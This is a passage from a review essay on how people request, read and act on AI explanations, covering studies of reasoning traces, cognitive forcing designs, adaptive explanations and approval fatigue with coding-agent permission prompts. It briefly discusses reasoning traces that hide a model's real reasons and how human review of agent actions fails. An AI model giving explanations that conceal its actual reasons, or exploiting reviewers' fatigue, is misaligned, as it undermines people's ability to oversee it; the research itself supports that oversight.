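The illusion of explanatory depth fits under cognitive value. The paper gives the example of a user who has worked with an assistant for weeks, thinks they know how it works and skips its explanations, although they have noticed only superficial patterns. The mistake in Chan's second experiment concerns instrumental value, but neither of the biases the paper lists under that value, trusting the AI too much and feeling too much in control, describes it. Participants could misjudge the explanation just by overlooking how it combined with the note.

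Chan's main experiment is harder to classify. A participant who skips the explanation to avoid feeling guilty has a hedonic motive. One who skips it to protect the bonus has something closer to an instrumental motive, but Beretta and Rinzivillo define instrumental value as help in making better decisions, without specifying for whom the decisions must be better. This participant fears that the explanation would lead to a fairer decision that pays less.

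The same account predicts that bias also sometimes leads people to request too many explanations. In another of the paper's examples, a user repeatedly asks a forecasting program why it predicts a bad outcome, believing that understanding the forecast will help to prevent that outcome. The outcome depends on events outside the user's control, so the explanations take time and change nothing.

*Not All Explanations Are Sought* is a position paper with no new data. The biases it describes could either raise or lower request rates, so a researcher could find one to fit almost any rate after the fact. To test the account, researchers would have to predict which explanations people will skip. Beretta and Rinzivillo suggest, for example, that users of a financial planning assistant might skip sections labelled "limitations" because reading them would cause anxiety. An experiment could put the same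 text one click away for all users, labelled "limitations" for half of them and "how this plan works" for the other half. If the anxiety account is right, the "limitations" label should get fewer clicks, and the difference should be larger for people planning with their own savings than with invented ones.

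## What users do with an explanation once it is open

Opening more explanations improves users' decisions only if they read the explanations, understand them and act on them correctly. Suppose users open the explanation for 20 of 100 wrong outputs. They read half of these explanations, understand half of the ones they read, and correct the output in four out of five cases they understand, so they catch four errors. They would catch at most eight if they opened twice as many explanations, or if they read every explanation they already open.

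If a new design gets more people to open explanations, the extra openings would probably be less useful than the original ones. People who skip explanations are less interested in them, so they may open them without reading.

### How long people read

Participants in one experiment so often spent little time on explanations that the researchers abandoned their original questions to study this behaviour. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analyses data from 283 paid online participants. Each participant looked at the records of 15 university students, including their grades and debts, and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI's suggestion, which was right in 11 of the 15 cases, and made a final choice.

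One group saw only the suggestion. The other three also saw an explanation of how much each fact had influenced it, shown automatically as highlighting in the student's record, a bar chart or text. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

In one of the bar-chart and text explanations, the researchers also hid an instruction to choose the answer that contradicted both the data and the AI. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not choose that answer. The figure probably exaggerates how often people ignored explanations, because the test came in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. Some participants may also have read the instruction and refused to give an answer they knew was wrong.

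Disagreement with the AI clearly predicted longer reading. Participants took 54% as long over the final choice when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. They also took longer when the first choice had taken longer, perhaps because they were less sure of it. Spillner and colleagues report a 26% increase for each doubling of the time spent on the first choice, but their coefficient implies about 18% if they used natural logarithms throughout. Neither experience with AI nor self-rated knowledge of the subject clearly predicted reading time.

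Participants took 4.0 times as long with the text as with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 1.9 times as long with the highlighting. Text takes longer to read than a few coloured cells, so the extra time does not show that people read the text more carefully.

People who choose to open an explanation probably read more than this. In Conati and colleagues' tutoring experiment, students who opened explanations spent an average of over half a minute per hint, although they were in a laboratory and had several pages to look at.

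### Changing their minds

Participants in Spillner and colleagues' study switched to the AI's answer 42.9% of the time when it differed from their own. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with the text as without an explanation (95% interval 2.0 to 21.7), and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart (1.2 to 20.7). The highlighting, which contained the same kind of information, had no clear effect. Participants who had taken longer over their first choice were less likely to change it.

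The format may not be the only reason for these differences. The researchers tested the text and bar chart in a second round, with new participants and a different AI, so people were not randomly assigned between these formats and the earlier ones.

Participants switched only a little more often when the AI was right (48% of cases) than when it was wrong (34%). Among people without experience of AI, those who read the text switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. The text persuaded them but barely helped them tell good advice from bad. Among people with experience of AI, the rates were 51% and 37%. The researchers did not test these subgroup differences statistically.

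Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 65.5% before participants saw the AI's suggestion to 72.3% afterwards. Accepting every suggestion without reading anything would have given 73%. Participants were right 75% of the time when they took less than two seconds over the final choice, and 67% when they took more than 20 seconds. The slow cases were probably harder, so reading may not have done any harm, but nothing in the experiment suggests that reading helped people improve on the AI.

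### Looking away from the evidence

Reading an explanation can take time away from checking the output. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, used eye-tracking glasses to study this in 16 hospital staff (12 ward managers or their assistants and 4 registered nurses). A program suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving someone a day off, and participants accepted or declined each one. Each participant used a version with explanations and a version without them, in random order. The explanations were brief phrases, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and appeared automatically.

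With explanations, the median share of viewing time that participants spent on the suggestions and explanations rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share they spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. They accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without, and their confidence hardly changed either.

Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations replaced some of the checking and served as a "reassurance cue". They compare the explanations with "placebic" ones, which increase trust regardless of their content. The pattern fits this account, but a fall in the plan's share of viewing time does not have to mean less checking. If someone looks at the plan for 120 seconds and the suggestions for 30, 15 extra seconds of reading would cut the plan's share from 80% to 73%. The average time on the plan did fall, from 124 to 104 seconds, but this varied too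 much between participants to be reliable.

The acceptance figures are also hard to interpret because the study did not score the suggestions as right or wrong. Participants could have accepted the same number of suggestions but chosen better ones. Their opinions of the explanations were more positive than the effect on their behaviour would suggest. Eleven found the explanations useful, and several said they were more willing to follow the advice. Three never noticed the explanations.

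### Understanding a reasoning trace

Reasoning traces take more effort to read than a phrase under a suggestion. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, 25 people rated DeepSeek R1's original traces, and other groups of 25 rated rewritten versions. Readers rated how well they understood the reasoning at 3.46 out of 5 for the original traces and 4.55 for summaries of under 100 words. The original traces also received much higher ratings for mental demand (4.65, compared with 2.87) and frustration (4.58, compared with 2.04).

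The original traces worked best for training three of the study's four smaller models. Text that is useful for training a model can therefore be tiring for a person to read. But the ratings measure how well people felt they understood, and the loan study by Chromik and colleagues suggests that this feeling can be mistaken.

#### Finding errors

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked fifty people from university classes to examine reasoning traces from GPT-5 in six formats. Some traces were correct, and others contained one planted error for the reader to locate.

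| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct traces | Located the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| One of several attempts, chosen by majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

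The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for locating errors. Participants thought errors would be easiest to locate in the series of smaller problems, and they did locate most of the errors there, but this format also led to the most false alarms. A company that chose a format by asking users which they liked could end up with one that makes mistakes harder to find.

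The difference between the false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% could easily be due to chance. Each participant judged each format only once in this task, and the rates would correspond to two false alarms in 26 traces and five in 24. The gap between 95.5% and 57.1% for locating errors is harder to attribute to chance. All of these rates probably overstate what ordinary users would achieve, since participants knew they were looking for errors and saw the same problem six times.

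Readers can't detect some errors from the trace alone. In an example from *When the Chain Breaks*, a model has to calculate the years between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, then subtracts correctly, so the answer is two years short. Checking whether each step follows from the last will not reveal the error.

Nine experienced users in that project's preliminary study described how they look for errors. Some start with the plan or the key assumptions, while others look for repetition, which may mean the model is struggling. They check facts with a web search or their own knowledge. The researchers then built a tool that automatically looks up factual claims and tests the logic of each step. Interviews with 16 people suggested that it made errors easier to find. But the tool also flags claims when its sources conflict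 or it finds none, so the user still has to judge whether a flagged step is wrong.

#### Whether the trace reflects the real reasons

A reader can understand a trace and still not know why the model gave its answer. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' step-by-step explanations did not reflect the factors that determined their answers. For example, a model could reject a loan application because of the applicant's postcode but produce a trace about income.

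How much it matters that a trace shows the model's real reasoning depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone checking a calculation can test each step, and the steps can be valid even if the model reached its answer another way. But someone checking for discrimination needs the real reasons, so if the model used a person's postcode, a confusing trace that includes it is better than a clear one that leaves it out.

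### Acting on a rationale

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested what people do when a recommendation comes with a persuasive reason. In a field experiment with a competition for health projects, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals and made 3,002 decisions. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community screeners. One group worked alone, another saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and another saw the same recommendation with a written rationale.

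People with AI help were 19% more likely to side with the AI's recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. The rationale made them more compliant, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone. Lane and colleagues found that people agreed more when the rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, but a false rationale can also have both qualities.

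Two versions of the paper differ on whether the rationale cancelled the benefit of the AI. The 2025 abstract reports that both groups with AI did better than the group without it. A later version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that only recommendations without a rationale improved decisions. It also concludes that the rationale "substantially" increased false negatives, meaning rejections of proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. It attributes this to fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice.

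The rationale may have made people stricter rather than worse at every kind of decision. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post about the experiment, reports that the rationale also reduced false positives, the weak proposals that evaluators let through. The post puts overall agreement with the AI at roughly 75% with or without the rationale, so the extra compliance seems to have been concentrated in rejections. Extra strictness might be useful in fraud screening, where missing a bad case is expensive, but in a search for promising ideas it discards proposals that people may never look at again.

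Closer engagement may have protected some evaluators. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, used mouse tracking and linked deeper engagement with more overrides. This does not show that reading caused the overrides, since someone who already doubts a recommendation has more reason to study it.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations made people rely more on a model's predictions, but their decisions were no more accurate than with the prediction alone. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that in a skin lesion study with doctors and laypeople, adding explanations to an AI's prediction could sometimes do more harm than good.

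### Explanations without an answer

Most of these systems gave people an answer along with the reasons for it, so people could finish the task without thinking about the reasons. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested what happens when people have to think about the reasons. Participants chose which of two meals had more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. For each fact, participants answered one question alone, a second with help from a simulated AI, and a third alone, which showed whether they had learned the fact.

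Progress is measured as a share of the possible improvement. Someone who goes from 50% to 75% correct scores 0.5, because they have closed half the gap to a perfect score. For the baseline in the table, the same participants answered questions about other facts without AI help and were told only whether they were right.

| What the AI gave | Participants | Benefit on the question with help | Learning | Learning at baseline |
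|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, after the participant's own answer | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs helped people answer the current question, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than the baseline did. Without a recommendation, a sentence about avocados leads to the right answer only if the reader works out which meal it supports. Gajos and Mamykina repeated this last experiment with new participants and found the same pattern.

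Making participants answer first did not have this effect. They had already chosen a meal when the recommendation arrived, but they could still accept or reject it without using the explanation. Spillner and colleagues' participants were in the same position.

Leaving out the recommendation helped some people more than others. People with a high Need for Cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, learned more from the explanation alone (0.39) than people with a low one (0.26). The layout may also have contributed to this benefit, because green arrows pointed to the explanation in this version and to the recommended meal in the others.

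The simulated AI was also always right, so the experiments don't show whether people would have caught a false explanation. They do show that people thought harder about an explanation when they needed it to reach an answer. But someone who believes a false statement about avocados will choose the wrong meal even if they reason carefully from it.

### When opening an explanation helps

An explanation of a wrong output can expose the error to a user who would have accepted the output, or persuade a user to accept an output they would have rejected. Suppose users open the explanations for 100 wrong outputs, of which they would otherwise have accepted 40 and rejected 60. If the explanations expose the error in half of the 40, they prevent 20 mistakes. If they also persuade users to accept a third of the 60, they cause 20 mistakes, and the total remains 40.

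If the same users had been trusting enough to accept 80 of the outputs, the same explanations would have prevented 40 mistakes and caused about seven. Explanations of wrong outputs are therefore most useful to people who don't suspect an error. But these people rarely ask for explanations, because users mostly ask when an output surprises them, and Spillner and colleagues' results suggest that they also read less when an explanation appears without a request.

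An explanation can help users who doubt a correct output by persuading them to accept it. But it needs to be more convincing when the output is right than when it is wrong. The highlighted path in the maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues met this condition, because a wrong path visibly went through a wall. Errors are harder to see in a fluent rationale for rejecting a health project, so an evaluator has to check the rationale against the proposal.

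An explanation's effect also depends on what the reader already knows. In the earlier example of the furniture maker's loan, the calculation would alert an expert to the mistake but only reassure a novice.

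## Interface changes that get more explanations read

The surest way to get more explanations read is to show them automatically. In a study of a tutoring program, students who saw the first page of each explanation without asking spent about five times as long looking at explanations as students who had to click a button. Other designs try to make users think harder, for example by hiding the AI's advice for a while. These reduce overreliance in some experiments, but perhaps not because people read the explanations. All of these changes annoy some users, and their effects may fade with repetition.

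### Opening the first page automatically

In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024), Bahel, Sriram and Conati redesigned the explanation window of the tutoring program that Conati and colleagues had studied. The new version was for students low in both Need for Cognition and conscientiousness. The earlier results suggested that these students were likely to skip explanations that would help them.

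In a pilot, the researchers compared two ways to get students to see an explanation. One version briefly prevented students from closing a hint, so they could only open its explanation. The other automatically opened the explanation's first page beside the hint. Students preferred the automatic page, but it was so prominent that they looked at it before the hint and got confused. The researchers made the hint stand out more and added a sentence about what the new window was for. In a further pilot, students looked at the hint first.

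For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 39 students who scored below the earlier study's median on both traits. Sixteen used the original version, in which students click a button to see the first page, and 23 used the new version. Three of the 23 received no hints, leaving 20 in that group.

| | Original version (16 students) | Automatic first page (20 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the first page themselves | 7 (44%) | Not needed |
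| Went beyond the first page | 3 (19%) | 14 (70%) |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
| Average improvement, as a share of the possible improvement | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The last two rows leave out a few students with missing eye-tracking data or extreme values.

The 44% is well below the 80% who opened an explanation in the earlier study. Sixteen students are too few for a precise estimate, but one would expect a lower figure from people chosen partly for a trait associated with skipping explanations.

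Students with the automatic page looked at it for an average of 12 seconds per hint, even though they had not asked for it. That is about as long as the six control students in the same analysis who had opened it themselves (13 seconds). The increase in further reading may be partly because, with the first page already open, the next one was one click away instead of two.

#### Learning and understanding

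Students with the new version closed 70% of the gap between their first test score and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the control group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student with the new version would learn more than a randomly chosen control student about 98% of the time. That is an unusually large effect for changing when a window opens. In the earlier experiment, students who opened explanations had not learned significantly more than students who had none. The result needs repeating with more people before designers rely on its size.

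Bahel and colleagues also found that students who looked at explanations for longer tended to learn more (correlation 0.5), but they calculated this for both groups together. One group read more and learned more, so combining the groups would produce a correlation even if reading time made no difference within either group. The two control students who spent the longest on the deeper pages learned very little, and one did worse on the second test than on the first.

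Students with the new version also rated their general understanding of the hints higher, although such ratings can be too generous.

#### The warning box

The new version also displayed a warning if a student tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds, the median time that students high in Need for Cognition had spent on explanations in the earlier study. The warning gave reasons for reading the explanation and asked whether the student still wanted to close it. Ten of the 20 students saw it, and seven of them closed the explanation anyway. The other three stayed for another 10, 20 and 28 seconds and opened one, three and five more pages.

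Four of the seven students had already spent more than 27 seconds in the explanation window on an earlier visit. Different hints shared some of the same text, so these students had a good reason to leave sooner. Bahel and colleagues suggest adjusting the time limit to account for earlier visits.

#### Why nine students never opened an explanation

Nine of the 16 students with the original version never opened an explanation. Four saw no need for one, three did not notice the button, and two wanted to concentrate on the problem. Opening the explanation page automatically would help the three who missed the button and might show the four who saw no need for explanations that they are useful, but it would make things worse for the two who wanted to concentrate.

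Students with the automatic page tended to find the explanations more distracting and confusing than control students did, but the difference was not statistically significant and the average ratings were still favourable. The comparison is also biased against the automatic page, because the only control students who rated the explanations were those who had chosen to open one.

The researchers asked six students why they had rated the automatic version poorly. Two found the explanations too wordy, two thought the hints were unimportant, and two said the hints and explanations appeared too often.

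### Making users ask for the advice

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they accept an output, much as doctors use checklists or pause before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether such steps would make people examine AI explanations more carefully. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is.

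Participants looked at photographs of meals. For each one, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and what to use instead. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and gave the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for four possible replacements. For a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else. Participants could catch this error by comparing the ingredients in the explanation with the photograph.

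The researchers tested three forcing designs:

- In the *on demand* design, a button labelled "See AI's suggestion" revealed the suggestion and the explanation together.
- In the *update* design, participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- In the *wait* design, participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the suggestion and explanation appeared.

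They compared these with two designs that showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, one of which also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain. Some participants had no AI for some meals. The analysis covers 199 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each tried two versions of the task.

| Finding the main source of carbohydrate | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
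|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Correct across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people who had no AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Forcing left accuracy across all meals almost unchanged. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the main source of carbohydrate about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. This loss nearly cancelled the gain on the meals the AI got wrong.

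The benefit was also smaller for the full answer, including the replacement. Overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could easily be chance.

#### What the button measured

The button in the *on demand* design controlled the AI's suggestion as well as its explanation, so the design doesn't isolate the effect of offering explanations on demand. People who didn't click had no advice to follow, so overreliance could fall without anyone reading an explanation more carefully. For example, if people accepted 64% of the wrong suggestions they saw but clicked the button for only three quarters of the meals, they would follow the AI on 48% of the meals it got wrong, which happens to equal the average for the forcing designs.

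Click counts would help test this, but Buçinca and colleagues do not report how often people used the button. They found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so the 48% combines the results for all three.

In the *update* and *wait* designs, everyone eventually saw the suggestion, so skipped suggestions can't account for any improvement. But people had time to form their own answer first, which could have improved their decisions even if they ignored the explanation. A test of on-demand explanations would show everyone the suggestion and put only the explanation behind a button. Researchers could log the clicks and compare this version with one that shows the explanation automatically and one that has no explanation.

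### Showing part of an explanation

A partial explanation shows some of the reasoning and leaves the user to work out the rest. In the maze task that Vasconcelos and colleagues used, for example, the AI could highlight only the first half of its path. If a wrong path crosses one wall and the crossing is equally likely to be anywhere along the path, half of the errors would be visible immediately. The user would have to continue the path to catch the others.

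Sander de Jong and three colleagues published an experiment on partial explanations in 2025. According to de Jong's (2026) summary in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, participants engaged with the partial explanation when they felt able to reason independently, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. As in the experiment with meals, people high in Need for Cognition benefited more.

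*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, probably describes the same experiment. It reports that partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but that complete solutions reduced it more.

This fits the maze studies, in which overreliance rose when an explanation took more work to use. Leaving out steps adds work, especially on difficult problems, where people are least able to supply the missing steps themselves. A partial explanation therefore suits problems that are just within the user's ability. If users can't complete the reasoning, a full explanation at least gives them something to check.

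Partial explanations may still help people learn more. In Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition study, participants learned more when the AI explained a fact and left them to choose the meal. De Jong suggests that withholding an AI's advice could similarly help novices develop their own reasoning, but that doing so may be tedious for experts who can already judge the advice.

### Letting the system decide when to explain

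Instead of waiting for a request or explaining everything, a system could explain itself when it detects that the user needs it. Krause and Vossen (2020), in *When to explain*, classify the events that could trigger an explanation. Direct triggers include a question, a command and an urgent matter that the user has overlooked. They argue that a system that relied on questions would miss many other occasions, which they call indirect triggers:

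- The user seems confused. Signs include lowered eyebrows with tightened eyelids, head-scratching and filler words, with "um" indicating more uncertainty than "uh".
- The system is uncertain, for example because several answers are equally likely.
- The user and the system have conflicting beliefs, because one has misunderstood the other or the user is wrong about a fact.
- The user understands the system's plan but disagrees with it.

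Detecting confusion could help people who notice an anomaly but do not ask about it, although the system would need a camera or microphone to observe them. It would not help people who calmly accept a plausible error, or people who have no idea what the answer should be and so have no belief for it to contradict. The system's own uncertainty is a more promising signal in these cases because it does not depend on the user noticing anything.

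#### A test on a simulated smartwatch

Krause and Vossen did not test their triggers on users. *Less or More* (Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that used its own uncertainty as a trigger. Forty-four people watched 30-second first-person videos and imagined that the view was their own. After each video, a smartwatch simulated on the computer screen recommended an action, such as opening a playlist, and they could accept or dismiss it.

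Each participant used each of four versions for ten videos. One gave no explanation, and another always displayed an explanation in ordinary sentences. A third always displayed four short items with icons: the wearer's goal, activity, location and an object they were using. The adaptive version displayed the same four items automatically when the system had low confidence in its recommendation and otherwise hid them behind a toggle button. Half of the recommendations in each version were low-confidence.

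The system estimated confidence by prompting a language model for a recommendation and a confidence level. It then repeated the request five times with more randomness and combined the confidence level with how closely the answers agreed. In a check with 27 videos, this estimate had a correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings of how likely the recommendations were to be correct. The confidence level alone had no clear correlation with those ratings.

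Participants were 0.43 points less satisfied, on a seven-point scale, with the AI's recommendations in the adaptive version than when the four items were always visible. Their acceptance rate was also about 6 percentage points lower. Thirty participants disliked the extra effort of the adaptive version, and one called the added button "an unnecessary step". But many also liked being able to turn explanations on and off, and the three versions with explanations did not clearly differ in the final rankings.

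Hiding explanations did not clearly save time. Participants took 1.9 seconds longer to decide when the four items were always visible, and 2.7 seconds longer with the adaptive version, than with no explanation.

The lower acceptance rate isn't necessarily a failure, because people may have rejected more of the bad recommendations. The published rates do not separate good recommendations from bad ones. The researchers suggest that people accepted more when the items were always visible because they had less time to "overthink". They do not report how often people used the toggle, so the study gives no request rate for the high-confidence recommendations.

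A more basic problem with adaptive display is that it hides the explanation when the program makes an error with high confidence. In the earlier example of the furniture maker's loan, the program divides one number by another and gets 2.0 every time. The calculation involves no uncertainty, so the explanation would stay hidden. If users have learned that explanations appear only for uncertain ratings, they may even take a missing explanation as a sign that the rating is safe to trust.

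### Annoyance and habituation

Designs that make people think can be unpopular because of the thinking they require. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people rated the forcing designs as more complex. Participants who trusted the AI less and were less keen to use the system frequently also tended to do better when it was wrong. The researchers warn that users may resist such systems, in which case the designs would prevent errors only where people had to use them.

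Forcing people to think also takes time. A 30-second wait before each recommendation would add an hour and 40 minutes to the day of someone who makes 200 decisions. De Jong points out that workplaces that measure speed will find this hard to justify, especially if a competing product gives the same advice immediately. *To Trust or to Think* proposes using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it would improve the decision. If that were one decision in ten, the waits would total ten minutes a day. But the system would have to predict which cases those are, and it could again miss the errors it makes with confidence.

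According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, too much interruption can increase mental load and reduce performance.

Habituation is a bigger problem for automatic explanations. In the tutoring experiment, students looked at the first page for about 5 to 40 seconds on most of its first three appearances, but for 0.8 to 5 seconds on the fourth to sixth. Much of this decline may be harmless, because the page repeated material they had already read. Testing a page with new content each time would show whether students had learned the old material or stopped reading.

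Bahel and colleagues suggest putting the explanation back behind a button once a student starts paying less attention. This would reduce the annoyance, but a student who had stopped looking would then have to notice that the explanation for a later hint was worth opening.

Reminders to think can also lose their effect over time. De Jong warns that people who see the same prompt repeatedly may learn to respond without thinking, as they do with computer security warnings. In a thesis on AI support for high-stakes decisions, Zhang found that people were especially prone to over-rely on the AI when decisions were difficult and after repeated interactions with it. Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session, so they can't show whether forcing people to think still works after a month.

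### Who benefits

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly helped people high in Need for Cognition. They split participants at the median score on that trait and looked at the meals the AI got wrong.

| When the AI was wrong | High Need for Cognition | Low Need for Cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | 77% fell to 57% | 50% fell to 37% |
| Found the main source of carbohydrate | 8% rose to 29% | 9% rose to 26% |
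| Also chose the best replacement | 2% rose to 11% | 3% rose to 6% |

The difference between the groups is less clear than the conclusion suggests. Both groups became much better at finding the source of carbohydrate, by 21 and 17 percentage points. The gain on the whole task was statistically significant only for people high in Need for Cognition, but that does not prove that the groups differ. The researchers analysed the groups separately and do not report a direct test of whether forcing helped one more.

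People high in Need for Cognition also liked forcing less than the others did. Their trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56 out of 5, while the others' trust stayed at 3.93. They may have found it irritating to wait for advice they felt able to evaluate immediately.

Later evidence on cognitive forcing is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance on AI, lists it among the methods with positive effects. But *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in Need for Cognition.

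People low in Need for Cognition, who do not enjoy effortful thinking, may gain more from designs that save them work. The automatic page in the tutoring program removed a click, and students low in this trait read more. Cau and Spano (2025) found that people low in the trait relied on AI advice more appropriately when they had local explanations, which explain a single prediction. The studies used different tasks, so the pattern is only suggestive. Testing it would require giving people with high and low scores both an automatic explanation and a forcing design for the same task.

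Everyone in the tutoring experiment was low in both traits, so it can't show that only some students should have the automatic page. The best reason not to show it to everyone is the earlier study's weak evidence that explanations can hinder highly conscientious students. If that result holds, the program would need information about each student's personality, which Bahel and colleagues hope eventually to infer from eye movements and clicks. Letting students turn the page off would be simpler and less intrusive, but the students most likely to do so may be the ones it was meant to help.

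## Oversight that depends on users asking

Some organisations rely on a person to catch an AI system's errors but show that person an explanation only on request. This works only if people ask when something is wrong, and mostly they don't. Requiring people to approve every action is also unreliable. Users of one coding agent approve nearly every action it proposes, and in an experiment most people approved a clearly dangerous one. Explanations that few people open can still be useful in disputes and audits. To find errors that nobody suspects, an organisation has to review outputs even when there have been no complaints.

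### The argument for relying on requests

The argument has three premises:

1. A person can correct the output before it causes harm.
2. The explanation would show that person the error.
3. The person will ask for the explanation when there is an error.

If all three are true, a low request rate is not a concern, because users are saving their time for the outputs that need it.

Employers largely decide whether people can correct an output. A bank can let its clerks overrule a loan program and give them enough time to do it. Correcting outputs is harder with AI agents, which do things such as run code and send emails, because some actions cannot be undone.

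Explanations vary in how well they reveal errors. The highlighted path in the maze studies revealed them very well, while a reasoning trace that leaves out the model's real reasons may hide the error completely. Designers can measure this before they release a system by planting errors, giving people the explanations and counting how many errors they find.

Of the assumptions behind this kind of oversight, the evidence least supports the one that people will ask for explanations. Users ask mainly when an output surprises them. Many errors look normal, so users are least likely to ask about them, even though these are the errors for which an explanation matters most. Users also skip explanations to save time, because they think they already know enough, or occasionally because they would rather not know. Improving the explanations does little to change this, since people who haven't opened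 them can't see that they have improved.

### Errors caught in 1,000 outputs

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Ten of the wrong outputs look odd, and users request explanations for 60% of them. The other 40 look ordinary, and users request explanations for 7% of them. The 7% is how often people in the diary study wanted an explanation, and the other numbers are assumptions.

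Users then open six explanations of odd-looking errors and 2.8 of ordinary-looking ones, or 8.8 in total. If they read half of the explanations they open, and half of those reveal the error, they catch an average of 2.2 errors out of 50.

| Change to the example | Explanations of errors on screen | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| Users ask about twice as many ordinary-looking errors | 11.6 | 2.9 |
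| Users ask about every odd-looking error | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| Users read every explanation they open | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Users read every explanation they open, and each one reveals the error | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| The system shows every explanation, and users still read half | 50 | 12.5 |

Even with perfect explanations and perfect readers, 41 of the 50 errors would remain, because nobody would have asked about them.

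Showing every explanation automatically catches the most errors, but only if users keep reading half of them, and they probably wouldn't. The system can't identify the 50 wrong outputs, so it would have to show all 1,000 explanations. At 40 seconds each, reading half of them would take more than five hours. Most would also accompany outputs the user didn't doubt, and people spend less time on those. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, half of all final decisions took less than six seconds.

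Users would still catch more errors with automatic display than by requesting explanations if they noticed more than 4.4% of the errors (2.2 out of 50). That threshold is low, but people who have to check everything can end up barely above it.

### When the system asks for approval

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. The prompt shows the command instead of explaining it, but reviewing these prompts is similar to reading automatic explanations, because nearly all of the text is harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

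According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since a perfectly careful user would approve 99% if only 1% of commands deserved to be rejected.

An experiment provides better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

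In the example above, users would catch 6.8 of the 50 errors at a rate of 13.6%. At a rate of 5%, they would catch 2.5, hardly more than the 2.2 they catch by asking for explanations, and they would have to click through 1,000 prompts to do it. The comparison is loose, because a dangerous command differs from an error such as a wrong loan assessment.

The experiment may also overstate how careless people are. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage their own projects. And fatigue may not explain all of the drop over a session, because people who click quickly get through more prompts and so account for more of the later ones.

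#### Replacing the reviewer

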